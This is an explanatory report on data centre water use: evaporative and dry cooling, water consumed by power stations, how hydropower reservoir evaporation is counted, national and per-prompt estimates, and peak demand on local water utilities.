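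The seasons affect each system differently. A dry system's WUE stays at zero, but its PUE rises in summer. A hybrid cooler, which can run wet or dry, evaporates little water in winter and a lot in summer. An open tower evaporates water all year, though less in cold weather. Weller and Nichols found large swings by month and by hour in El Paso and in humid Houston. An annual WUE averages out these swings, including the peak in water demand during the hottest hours.

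Water use can vary as much between designs as between climates. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports simulated WUEs across 15 American climate zones of 0.09 to 1.80 for hyperscale sites and 1.99 to 4.00 for traditional evaporative ones. At a given location, the choice of technology changes water use about tenfold on average.

Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled servers with closed-circuit towers in 57 cities around the world. WUE ranged from 0.38 to 2.63, with the highest values in hot, dry places. These figures assume that the sprays run whenever the outdoor temperature is above 1°C. Starting them later saves most of the water:

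| Outdoor temperature at which sprays start | Median WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|
| 1°C | 1.21 |
| 10°C | 0.82 |
| 20°C | 0.37 |
| 30°C | 0.03 |
| 40°C | 0.00 |

The medians cover all the climates and coolant temperatures from 20°C to 50°C. At the cooler end, a later start makes fans and chillers work harder. Two identical towers in the same town can still have very different WUEs because their operators chose different settings.

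Operators chose evaporative cooling partly because the electricity it saves can be worth much more than the water it uses. If a cooling tower lowers the PUE of a site with 10 MW of servers from 1.5 to 1.2, it saves about 26,000 MWh a year at full load. That electricity is worth $2.3 million at the Texas price of $86.90 per MWh that Mokkapati and Das use. If the tower evaporates 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour the servers use, it needs about 131,000 cubic metres of water a year. This water costs $130,000 to $390,000 at $1 to $3 per cubic metre, the range of Australian charges in *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* (2026). Evaporation also commonly cuts peak cooling power in summer, when the grid is under most strain, by 25 to 35% compared with dry cooling, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. If the grid connection limits how many servers a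 site can run, the operator can use the saved power for computing.

Prices do not reflect how scarce the water is, and generating the extra electricity for dry cooling also uses water. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights water use by local scarcity and compares an evaporative site with a PUE of 1.2 to dry sites with PUEs of up to 2.0. Dry cooling still has the lower weighted water use as long as its PUE is no more than about 1.5.

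### Why warmer coolant changes the trade

Air-cooled servers need air at roughly room temperature, but liquid carries heat away so effectively that it can cool a chip while being much warmer. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin generation to accept water at up to 45°C. A dry cooler can usually cool water to within 5°C of the outside air temperature, so it can supply water at 45°C in any weather up to 40°C, without a chiller or evaporation.

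Zhang and colleagues calculate that dry coolers could supply 45°C water for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land. They could supply 49°C water just as reliably in every climate zone, although Abu Dhabi, the most demanding of the 57 cities, needs 50°C. Evaporative systems could match that reliability with cooler water, at 33°C everywhere except Abu Dhabi, which needs 34°C.

Evaporation saves little electricity when the coolant is this warm. Mokkapati and Das modelled 10 MW sites with coolant at 41.7°C in 12 cities in the American West. At El Paso, dry coolers sized for the hottest design weather use 787 MWh a year, only about 0.9% of what 10 MW of servers would use. Adiabatic coolers, which wet the air, use 668 MWh. With coolers sized for slightly milder design weather, the saving from adiabatic cooling ranges from nothing to 31%. Dry cooling is about $25,400 a year cheaper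 there on average, before counting equipment and charges for peak demand, which would favour adiabatic cooling.

Across the cities where both systems work, adiabatic cooling uses 30 to 210 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour it saves. The tower in the earlier example, which lowered PUE from 1.5 to 1.2, used 5 litres per kilowatt-hour saved. Generating a kilowatt-hour on the American grid consumes about 1.9 litres, so wetting the air for warm coolant increases total water use. The lead author works for a cooling company, whose unpublished software produced the numbers. But the paper argues for adiabatic cooling, which makes this unfavourable result more credible.

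Zhang and colleagues find that dry cooling uses slightly less electricity than evaporative cooling in 76% of their combinations of climate and coolant temperature. The median PUE is 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative cooling. The difference arises because the spray pumps run continuously at constant power, while slow-running fans draw very little. Switching the sprays off in mild weather would remove some of the difference.

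Extreme heat is one of several limits on dry cooling with warm coolant. Phoenix's design temperature is 44.0°C, so coolant at 45°C would be only 1°C warmer than the air, and cooling it would take a very large bank of coolers. A 5°C gap would require coolant at 49°C. Even a site that can use dry cooling for 99.5% of the year needs chillers, sprays or a way to reduce its load for the remaining hours, which can total up to 44.

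Chips also draw more power when they are hotter, because more current leaks through their transistors. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues estimate that evaporatively cooled sites use the least total electricity with coolant at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Warmer coolant continues to lower PUE beyond those points because the extra server power counts as IT electricity, which also makes WUE look better. Better cold plates may reduce this extra power use, but it is unclear whether Vera Rubin's power use stays constant at 45°C.

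Air-cooled components also make it harder to use warm coolant. Weller and Nichols chose a 24°C loop because it had to serve both liquid-cooled chips and air-cooled equipment. A single loop at that temperature gives up most of the advantage of warm coolant. To keep that advantage, a site needs a separate, cooler loop for the air.

### What operators have built

One large data centre already uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporative assistance for its other servers, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). Its designers were balancing peak power against the limited water that the local community could supply.

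Other new sites still rely on evaporation. Weller and Nichols report that some recent hyperscale data centres bring in outside air, cool it by evaporation when necessary, and use it to cool the liquid for the servers. The heat from liquid-cooled chips then leaves the building in the exhaust air. Operators also use this design to fit liquid-cooled servers into older buildings. It uses little water compared with cooling towers, but these sites still consume some water even though their servers are liquid-cooled.

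In 2016 NREL gave its computing centre a hybrid cooling system by adding a thermosyphon, a cooler in which refrigerant boils, rises to a coil in the outside air, condenses and flows back down. Over the following year the thermosyphon removed 42% of the heat, the towers removed 47%, and the laboratory used 11% to warm buildings. WUE was 0.7, half what it would have been with towers alone, and PUE was 1.034. The servers drew less than 1 MW on average, so a gigawatt campus would need the equivalent of more than a thousand such systems.

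Dry cooling need not cost much more overall. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a Californian case in which switching to dry cooling saved 12.9 million litres of water a month and raised total costs by 0.7%. The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) also describes near-zero-water designs as only slightly more expensive, and reports that some hyperscale operators are adopting them.

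Company averages are already well below what full-time evaporation would produce. Amazon reported a WUE of 0.15 for 2024, Meta has reported 0.18, and Microsoft reported 0.30 in 2025. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes 1.5 litres of evaporated water, so Amazon's figure means that evaporation removes only about a tenth of its servers' heat, if nearly all the water evaporates. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which compares the 20 largest operators, also ranks Amazon's cloud business lowest and Meta second lowest. Amazon funded that study, and seven of the 20 operators publish no WUE.

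A company's average water use is a poor guide to a new AI site's, because it mixes old and new buildings in different climates. *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* collects 83 reported values for water use per kilowatt-hour, some for single sites and some for whole companies. Sites with dry, closed-loop liquid cooling report almost no water use, while sites with evaporative cooling report up to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Of the 83 values, 23 are above 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, the target in a European industry pledge. Most of the values come from companies' own reports and trade articles, and operators with poor figures have less reason to publish them.

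## Water used to generate the electricity, and the national totals

The low company averages for cooling water, such as Amazon's 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, cover only water used on site. Power stations often consume several times as much to generate the same electricity.

### How power stations consume water

Coal plants, nuclear plants and most large gas plants boil water into steam to drive a turbine. Cooling water then condenses the steam so pumps can return it to the boiler. The cooling water carries away the heat the turbine could not turn into electricity, either up a cooling tower as vapour or back to a river.

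A nuclear plant converts about a third of its heat into electricity, so it gives off about 2 kWh of heat for every kilowatt-hour it generates. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would take about 3 litres of water, at 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. Actual consumption is somewhat lower because some of the heat leaves without evaporating water. Gas plants use much less water because the burning gas drives one turbine directly, its leftover heat makes steam for another, and part of the remaining heat leaves through the chimney.

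The energy water intensity factor (EWIF) is the number of litres a power source withdraws or consumes per kilowatt-hour. Guidi and Dominici, in *The hidden water geography of U.S. hyperscale data centers* (2026), used these values for consumption:

| Source of electricity | Litres consumed per kWh |
|---|---|
| Hydropower | 8.0 |
| Nuclear | 2.5 |
| Coal | 1.9 |
| Gas | 0.7 |
| Solar | 0.1 |
| Wind | 0.0 |

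In the literature that Masanet reviews, withdrawal factors range from zero to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, while consumption factors stay below 5 for every source except hydropower. The highest withdrawals are at plants with once-through cooling, which return nearly all the water to its source. Some factors also include water used earlier in the supply chain, for instance to wash coal or make solar panels.

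### One site on two grids

To estimate a data centre's total water use, analysts add the water used on site to the water used for its electricity:

water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × EWIF

The second term includes PUE because power stations also supply the electricity for cooling and losses. Both terms must measure the same thing, so calculating water consumption requires a WUE and an EWIF that are both based on consumption.

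The site in the earlier example has 10 MW of servers, which use 240,000 kWh a day. Its cooling tower evaporates 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and its PUE is 1.2, so it draws 288,000 kWh a day in total. One hypothetical grid gets 50% of its electricity from gas, 20% from nuclear and 30% from wind. With Guidi and Dominici's values, its EWIF is 0.85. A second hypothetical grid gets 60% from hydropower, 20% from gas and 20% from wind, so its EWIF is 4.94. The last column repeats the second grid without counting water for hydropower.

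| Litres consumed a day | Gas, nuclear and wind | Mostly hydropower | Mostly hydropower, dams counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the site | 360,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| At power stations | 245,000 | 1,423,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 605,000 | 1,783,000 | 400,000 |
| Total with dry cooling and a PUE of 1.5 | 306,000 | 1,778,000 | 50,000 |

On the first grid, dry cooling halves total water consumption even though it needs more electricity. On the hydropower grid it saves almost no water, because a cooling tower evaporates 5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it saves, and the grid consumes nearly 5 litres to generate that kilowatt-hour. If the analyst counts no water for the dams, dry cooling cuts consumption on that grid by seven-eighths. Which design uses the least water can therefore depend on how the analyst counts reservoir evaporation.

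### Counting evaporation from reservoirs

Hydroelectric plants lose water through evaporation from their reservoirs, which have large surfaces exposed to sun and wind. The turbines don't use up the water that flows through them. An analyst has to make two decisions to turn the evaporation losses into an EWIF.

The amount of water attributed to hydroelectricity depends on two choices. The first is whether to count all the evaporation from the reservoir (the gross method) or subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam (the net method). The second is how to divide the loss among the reservoir's uses, which may include irrigation, flood control and recreation as well as power. In Masanet's American example, counting gross evaporation and assigning all of it to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. Counting net evaporation and dividing it equally among the uses gives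 4.32 litres for the same reservoirs, about a twentieth as much.

For the example site on the hydropower grid, power-station water would be 14.6 million litres a day with the higher factor and 790,000 with the lower one. Guidi and Dominici's value of 8 is towards the low end.

Net evaporation is the better measure of what a dam changed, and dividing it among uses is reasonable when farmers and towns depend on the same reservoir. But neither method measures the effect of an additional data centre. Evaporation depends mainly on the reservoir's surface area and the weather, so a new electricity customer barely changes it unless the extra demand leads someone to build another dam. A water factor near zero is therefore more realistic for estimating the effect of an additional data centre.

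Withdrawal factors for hydropower can be even higher because some analysts count all the water that passes through the turbines as withdrawn, although it continues downstream and may pass through several more dams. Masanet notes that this method can make the withdrawal factor more than 1,000 times the consumption factor in the same region.

Of the studies in Masanet's review that estimated the water used to generate electricity, 85% neither mentioned hydropower nor explained how they counted evaporation from its reservoirs, so readers usually cannot tell which method a study used.

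### National and global totals

The most widely cited American estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre. It covers all data centres in the country, not only those used for AI. LBNL estimated that in 2023 data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons (66 billion litres) of water directly, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons (800 billion litres). The total is less than 1% of American water consumption, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026).

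The direct figure assumes that data centres consume half of the 35 billion gallons they take in, according to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, says a typical site consumes 74% of the water it takes in, which would raise the direct total to about 26 billion gallons. The overall total would change little because the indirect figure is much larger.

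The indirect figure equals 4.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour the data centres used. That is more than any fossil or nuclear value in Guidi and Dominici's list, so much of it almost certainly comes from hydropower reservoirs. In their model, hydropower supplies about a tenth of the electricity. Given their values for the other sources, hydropower would have to use about 33 litres per kilowatt-hour for the average to reach 4.5.

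Guidi and Dominici's estimate covers 472 American hyperscale sites in the year to March 2026. They estimated each site's electricity use from its capacity, at 66% utilisation, and applied the mix of power sources on its local grid. They assumed a WUE of 0.8 and a PUE of 1.25 at every site, because few sites publish their own figures. Estimated water consumption totalled 300 billion litres, three-quarters of it for generating electricity. Counting no water for hydropower lowers the total to 203 billion. Other assumptions about utilisation and cooling give totals from 205 to 451 billion. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes the result as AI's footprint, but the sites also run ordinary cloud services.

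The study's state figures are less reliable than its national ones. The supplement attributes 132 billion litres of power-station water to Oregon's sites, or about 9.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the 8 litres Guidi and Dominici assign to pure hydropower. The figures for the 15 listed states also add up to 437 billion litres, well above the national total of 300 billion.

The market research firm Bluefield Research estimates indirect consumption at 54 billion gallons (204 billion litres) in 2025, much less than LBNL's estimate, rising to 91 billion gallons by 2030, according to Water Finance & Management's *Which component of data centers presents the most risk for water?* If American data centres used a little over 200 TWh in 2025, Bluefield's figure for that year is about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, close to Guidi and Dominici's 1.1 without hydropower.

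The IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres worldwide consume about 560 billion litres of water a year. According to *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, the IEA attributes about two-thirds of this to electricity and a quarter to cooling. LBNL's total for the United States alone is 865 billion litres, so the two estimates cannot both be right if they define consumption the same way.

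Only one of these totals, by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, is specific to AI. In December 2025 he estimated that AI systems worldwide had a water footprint of 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres that year, including water for electricity. The range is wide mainly because companies do not disclose how much power their AI systems draw. AI-focused data centres used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, so his range would be 2.2 to 5.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Guidi and Dominici's average, which covers water used on site and for electricity, is 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour.

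De Vries-Gao compared his result to the world's annual consumption of bottled water. The comparison is roughly correct but makes the amount sound larger than it is, because bottled water is a tiny part of the water people use. His range is about 40 to 90 litres a year for each person on Earth, which is less than an average American home uses indoors in a day.

| Estimate | Scope | On site (billion litres) | For electricity (billion litres) |
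|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL | All US data centres, 2023 | 66 | 800 |
| Bluefield | US data centres, 2025 | not given here | 204 |
| Guidi and Dominici | 472 US hyperscale sites, 2025–26 | 74 | 226 |
| Guidi and Dominici, no water for hydropower | Same sites | 74 | 128 |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | about 140 | about 370 |
| De Vries-Gao | AI worldwide, 2025 | 313 to 765 in total | included in total |

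Generating electricity accounts for most of the water in each estimate that separates it from water used on site, but this is not necessarily true locally. The Desert Research Institute projected that by 2033, 12 planned data centre projects in Nevada would consume 5,021 to 37,343 acre-feet of water a year for cooling, depending on the design, and 12,448 acre-feet for electricity. The electricity figure is only about 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a site with evaporative cooling could easily use more water than the power stations that supply it.

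### Masanet's 24-fold range

Masanet used the formula above to make two estimates of American data centres' water consumption in 2030, with inputs taken from published work, to show how much an analyst's choices matter. The table also shows the effect of raising each input alone from its low value to its high one.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Effect on the low total |
|---|---|---|---|
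| IT electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh | 2.1 times |
| WUE | 0.22 | 2.5 | 2.7 times |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.6 times |
| EWIF | 1.11 | 7.6 | 5.9 times |
| Total consumption | 405 billion litres | 9,670 billion litres | 24 times |

The choice of EWIF matters most. The high value is poorly suited to 2030 because it is based on data from 1995 to 2000, and American utilities have since replaced much of their coal power with gas, wind and solar. The study that used this value took it from a 2016 LBNL report, which relied on a 2003 paper. The low value comes from Guidi and Dominici's work and excludes hydropower.

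The high estimate also combines assumptions that are unlikely to hold together. Its WUE of 2.5 assumes little liquid cooling, but electricity use would probably reach 612 TWh only through rapid growth in AI, much of it in liquid-cooled racks. The 24-fold range therefore shows how far apart two analysts could end up while citing a published source for every number, and is not a forecast. The range could be wider still, since nine recent projections of total data centre electricity use in 2030 run from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh.

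### Do data centres in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet?

*American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), a September 2026 article on the technology site TechRadar, reports that data centres in seven states "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water". An acre-foot is about 1.23 million litres, so the total would be almost 13 trillion litres, about 15 times LBNL's figure for direct and indirect consumption in the whole country.

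*Water Behind the Watts*, an August 2026 report by Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, estimates the water used for electricity at 3.4 trillion gallons a year, excluding cooling at the data centres. The report covers Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, which host about half of American data centres. *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026), Aquafornia's summary of a Bloomberg Law article, converts the estimate to 10.4 million acre-feet.

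In the summary reproduced in *Water Behind the Watts* (Maven's Notebook, 2026), Ceres writes that data centres "depend on" this water but does not specify whether power stations withdraw or consume it. *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* (Trellis) describes the figure as water withdrawn, and Facilities Dive reports that California "withdrew the most water".

Arithmetic supports that reading. Half of the 192 TWh that American data centres used in 2024 is 96 TWh, so Ceres's total comes to about 134 litres per kilowatt-hour. No plausible mix of consumption factors could produce that figure, since even the most extreme factor for hydropower is 84 litres. The 134 litres is also about three times the average withdrawal for American electricity, which is 11.6 gallons (44 litres) per kilowatt-hour.

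Much of the excess probably comes from California, which accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons. Trellis attributes this to the state's dependence on hydropower. California's data centres used 5.54 TWh in 2019. Even if they now used 20 TWh, 1.4 trillion gallons would be about 265 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporation could not account for this even if dams supplied all the electricity. The most likely explanation is that Ceres counted water flowing through turbines as withdrawn, which would count the same water again at each dam downstream.

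"Consume" is therefore the wrong word for the headline figure, which is 30 to 70 times too high as a measure of consumption. To supply these data centres, power stations would consume about 350,000 acre-feet at LBNL's average of 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, or about 150,000 acre-feet at Guidi and Dominici's 1.95 litres.

The comparison in the headlines is misleading for the same reason. California's cities use about 8 million acre-feet a year, which is delivered to homes and businesses and mostly treated for drinking. Power stations withdraw mostly untreated water, and most of it stays in the river or returns there. Withdrawals still matter because a plant may have to cut its output when a river is too low or too warm to cool it. They measure how much the power supply depends on water, which was Ceres's main concern.

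### Water per prompt

Estimates of the water used for a single chatbot prompt range from a few drops to a full bottle. Google's engineers reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water. Li and colleagues estimated in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2025) that a response of 150 to 300 words from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used 16.9 mL, 65 times as much.

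Google counted only water consumed at its data centres, while Li and colleagues counted 2.2 mL on site and 14.7 mL for generating the electricity. This difference in scope accounts for a factor of nearly 8 between the two estimates. Li and colleagues' on-site figure is also about 8 times Google's. They assumed that a response took about 4 Wh, roughly 17 times Google's measurement, but that cooling used about half as much water per kilowatt-hour as at Google.

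Adding the water used to generate electricity to Google's figure makes the comparison with Li and colleagues' estimate fairer. At Guidi and Dominici's 1.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 Wh adds about 0.5 mL, bringing the total to about 0.7 mL. At LBNL's 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total is 1.3 mL. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in energy figures, because Google measured an efficient recent system in use, while Li and colleagues relied on a published estimate for a much older model.

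Google's number is reasonable for a short text exchange, but not for AI use in general. It is a median, so it doesn't reflect the longest tasks, and an AI agent that writes software for hours does far more computing than a chatbot answering one question. Mistral's figure for its chatbot is not directly comparable to either of the others because it also covers hardware manufacturing.

The bottled-water comparison has changed as people have repeated it. Li and colleagues' estimate works out at a half-litre bottle for about 30 responses. At a May 2026 webinar summarised in Western States Water Council's *Data Centers*, the speaker said each 100-word prompt uses roughly a bottle. That resembles a 2024 calculation in the *Washington Post* that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, uses 519 mL to write a 100-word email.

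The claim that current chatbots use a bottle of water per prompt is not credible. At 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, including water used at power stations, half a litre corresponds to about 190 Wh. To use that much electricity, a prompt would have to occupy the whole eight-GPU Nvidia server described earlier at full power for more than 40 seconds. Such servers normally handle many users at once and can write 100 words for each of them in a few seconds.

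### Should data centres be charged for power-station water?

The main objection to counting indirect water use is that every electricity user causes it. Few people quote a water footprint for aluminium, though a 100 MW smelter and a 100 MW data centre on the same grid require the same amount of water at power stations. According to *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, data centres' electricity accounted for about 4.6% of the American power sector's water consumption in 2023, compared with 35.4% for the commercial sector as a whole.

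Power stations also usually use non-potable water from outside the public supply. A report that a data centre uses millions of litres a day can mislead residents if most of that water evaporates at a power station in another county, because they may reasonably assume it comes from their local supply.

Unlike a household, a data centre company can choose which grid to build on, what kind of power to contract for and whether to use extra electricity for dry cooling. It cannot judge that last choice without counting both the water used on site and the water used to generate the electricity. Data centres are also changing the power system. Ceres found that most power producers name data centres as a primary driver of rising demand, but few have considered what that growth means for water.

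Both arguments are sound because they apply to different uses of the figure for indirect water. Indirect water belongs in decisions about where to build, how to cool and which power stations to add. Including it in a comparison with another industry is misleading unless that industry's power-station water is counted too.

An average EWIF gives each customer a share of the water that all power stations already consume. Planning for a new data centre also calls for a different EWIF, because the centre adds to demand and the extra water consumed depends on which plants meet it. A new gas plant that consumes 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour would consume about 200,000 litres a day to supply the 10 MW example site. Wind turbines would consume almost none, but another plant would have to run when the wind dropped.

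Companies' renewable power contracts complicate the accounting for water, as they do for carbon. LBNL's estimate excludes these contracts and electricity generated on site, and ITIF considers this a reason to adjust the estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report matching 100% of their electricity with renewables, and wind and solar need very little water. But crediting the contracts is harder to justify for water than for carbon, because water saved by a wind farm in Texas does not replace river water that a power station evaporates in Virginia.

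Few operators publish their indirect water use. Meta does, and Boudreau (2026), in *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, reports that the company's indirect use is more than 20 times its direct use. Local officials have little control over indirect use. ITIF notes that American regulators generally handle water for electricity separately from water for data centre cooling, so a town that limits a site's cooling water may have no say over the power station that supplies the site.

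## Local water supply: scarcity and peak demand

Most data centres buy their cooling water from the utility that also supplies local homes, so their effect on local supply depends on how much water that utility can spare.

### The argument that data centre water is a minor matter

In *The AI water issue is fake*, Andy Masley makes the best-known case that people worry too much about data centres' use of water. Willison (2025) shared the essay on a widely read technology blog, and Bateman and Masley (2026) discussed its argument in a podcast. The essay covers the United States, and Masley accepts that data centres, like factories, need careful planning.

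American data centres consumed about 190 million litres of water a day on site in 2023, or 0.04% of the fresh water the country consumes. AI accounted for perhaps a fifth of that. With power-station water included, Masley puts the share for all data centres at 0.2%. LBNL's higher estimate raises it to about 0.5%.

By Masley's figures, golf courses consume over 30 times as much water as data centres do on site. If data centres' on-site use triples by 2030, it will equal the water used to irrigate about 1% of the country's irrigated corn.

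Data centres account for a small share of water use even in the Arizona desert. The state's data centres were on course to use about 3.4 billion litres in 2025, equal to 0.12% of the water used in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The county's golf courses use 3.8%. Masley calculates that data centres there generate 50 times as much tax revenue per litre as golf courses, so a dry city that needs a tax base should prefer data centres.

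One objection is that data centres use drinking water, while farms use untreated water. Masley replies that treatment costs only about a dollar per thousand gallons. Utilities also have high fixed costs, and a large, steady customer can lower the price for everyone by covering part of these costs.

Masley looked for places where data centres had raised household water costs and found only Newton County, Georgia, where a Meta campus was one of several causes. The county is better known for homes near the campus whose wells ran dry before the data centre opened. Residents blamed sediment from its construction.

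Masley also corrected a claim by the journalist Karen Hao that a data centre near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population (Undark, 2025). A mix-up over units had made the figure about a thousand times too high. Even the corrected figure is roughly as much as the whole population uses, which would be serious for the local utility.

### Why the comparison with golf is misleading

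*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* projects that American data centres will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons of water a year on site by 2030 if their water efficiency does not improve. That is only 0.1 to 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumes.

Data centres' on-site water use is 4 to 7% of the water consumed by customers of public water systems, which data centres rely on. It is 3% of golf courses' water use, but about 30% when counting only public water, because public systems supply about a tenth or less of golf courses' water. Data centres also evaporate 70 to 90% of the water they take in, while homes consume 5 to 15%.

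The tax argument is stronger, particularly for a desert city choosing between industries. But high tax revenue per litre doesn't ensure that a utility can deliver the water on the hottest day of the year. Taxes can pay for a new treatment plant, but the plant may take years to build.

### Water stress and scarcity-weighted use

Water stress occurs when demand for water is high relative to the local supply. To account for it, analysts multiply each litre used by a scarcity factor, which is higher where less water remains after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. For example, if the factor were 0.5 in a wet county and 20 in a dry one, a million litres would count as 500,000 in the first and 20 million in the second.

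*Balancing Bits and Drops* uses water-stress factors for each US county and month, and finds that nearly 75% of more than 4,000 data centres are in places with elevated stress in at least one month a year. This does not mean that three-quarters of them face shortages. USGS's *Integrated Water Availability in the Conterminous United States, 2010–20* finds severe stress on at least one indicator in 10 of 18 regions, but its indicators cover water quality and harm to river life as well as supply. Because stress is common by such measures, a map of data centres in "stressed" areas is only a first screening.

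Companies build data centres in dry places because those places have the power, land and fibre-optic connections they need. S&P, a financial data company, estimates that 43% of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Operators in these areas can use dry cooling, and southern Nevada requires it by banning evaporative cooling in new developments.

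### Two extremes: The Dalles and Phoenix

The same review reports an index that compares a data centre's water withdrawals with the local river's flow in a drought, minus 30% set aside for the environment. Two of the review's authors helped create the index. A standard 250 MW site would take 0.0008% of the available flow at The Dalles, a city on the Columbia River in Oregon, and 43% at Phoenix. The combined withdrawals of Phoenix's existing data centres already equal 103% of the available flow.

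Phoenix's data centres need more than the Salt River's available flow but use only about 0.12% of Maricopa County's water. Both figures can be true because the county uses far more water than the river has available. Based on the review's numbers, the river would have about 14 million litres a day available in a drought, while the county uses about 8 billion. Nearly all the county's water must therefore come from other sources, such as reservoirs and canals from the Colorado River. This makes the index a poor guide to whether Phoenix can supply a data centre, although the Colorado has shortages of its own.

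The Dalles, by contrast, stands beside an enormous river, but its water system can reliably supply only about 17 million litres a day. Google's demand there more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024, to about a third of the city's supply, and the city now wants to enlarge a reservoir in a national forest. Masley argues that a large business customer almost never causes a town with plenty of raw water to run short of treated water. The Dalles has not run short, and Google's fees have helped pay for upgrades, but its case shows that a data centre can strain a water system even where raw water is plentiful.

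### Peak demand

A water utility has to build for the day of highest demand. Its treatment plant can clean only a limited amount of water in 24 hours, however full the reservoir is, and its storage tanks can cover a shortfall for hours but not for a month-long heatwave. Engineers therefore use the peaking factor, which is a customer's highest daily demand divided by its average daily demand. For most customers it is 1.5 to 2.5.

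Peaking factors vary widely among data centres. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates a factor of about 2.2 for cooling towers that run all year, which is within the normal range. Sites that use evaporation only in hot weather have much higher factors, from 6 to over 30. At one such site in Iowa, water use in the busiest month was 4.3 times the average. Allowing for hotter days within that month gives a daily factor of about 6.5. Data centres served by Prince William Water in Virginia reached a factor of 10 in 2024.

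The highest figure comes from a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. It needs about 87,000 litres on an average day, roughly the indoor use of 170 American homes, but its requested supply for a peak day was 2.65 million litres, enough for about 5,000 homes.

A high peaking factor can be a side effect of saving water. An operator that evaporates water on 20 days a year instead of 365 uses much less over the year, but may still need almost as much on the hottest day. Some of the highest factors are also based on how much water companies requested, and companies often reserve more than they expect to use.

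The argument that a large customer lowers everyone's price is weaker when that customer's demand has high peaks. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* puts the cost of new capacity at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, based on 17 projects. The table compares two customers that each use an average of a million litres a day and pay $5.56 per thousand gallons, the average commercial price Masley cites.

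| | Ordinary customer | Data centre with hot-day evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| Peaking factor | 2 | 6.5 |
| Capacity needed (million litres a day) | 2 | 6.5 |
| Cost of new capacity | $5–21 million | $17–69 million |
| Water sales per year | $0.54 million | $0.54 million |
| Years of sales needed to cover the cost | 10–39 | 32–128 |

The calculation excludes running costs and interest. It also assumes that the utility has no spare capacity and charges only for water delivered. A utility with spare capacity may gain from either customer, but one without it needs to charge the data centre for the capacity it reserves, or other customers will pay for that capacity.

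Average water use can be misleading, as in Newton County, where Meta's site uses only about 2% of the county's water but another data centre project requested 23 million litres a day, more than the county could supply. Household water and sewer bills rose from $73 a month in 2015 to $85 in 2025. Without outside funding, upgrades for industry and other growth would raise water rates by 33% over two years.

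### How much of a utility's capacity one site can take

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* estimates how much of a utility's capacity a data centre's evaporation takes on a peak day:

share = average withdrawal × fraction evaporated × peaking factor ÷ utility's daily capacity

Across ten American sites, the result ranges from 0.2% to 134%. The table shows six of them.

| Site | Peaking factor | Basis for the factor | Share of capacity |
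|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana | 6.3 | Calculated from planned use | 134% |
| Google, Council Bluffs, Iowa | 6.5 | Borrowed from another Iowa site | 60% |
| Google, Mayes County, Oklahoma | 2.5 | Assumed | 57% |
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon | 2.21 | Measured in the surrounding supply zone | 49% |
| xAI, Memphis, Tennessee | 4.5 | Assumed | 1.3% |
| Google, Henderson, Nevada | 2.5 | Assumed | 0.2% |

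The size of the utility matters at least as much as the climate. Henderson is in a desert, but the system that supplies it also serves the Las Vegas area and can treat 3.4 billion litres a day. Lebanon has about 18,000 people, and its water system has a capacity of 17 million litres a day.

The individual percentages are rough, partly because the peaking factor is assumed at six of the ten sites. Council Bluffs' share would fall from 60% to about 20% if its demand peaked like that of The Dalles. Lebanon's 134% compares the finished campus's demand with the city's current capacity, before an expansion that will serve the campus. That demand is 25% of the planned new supply.

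The formula also understates the load on pipes and treatment plants, because they have to deliver all the water a site takes in, including the part it later drains to the sewer. Measured by total intake, Lebanon's figures are 174% of existing capacity and 32% of the new supply.

The review also projects that Council Bluffs and Mayes County will pass 100% by 2029. The projection assumes that each site's demand grows by 13% a year, in line with a national forecast for electricity, and that the utility adds no capacity. It is more useful as a warning to plan ahead than as a forecast.

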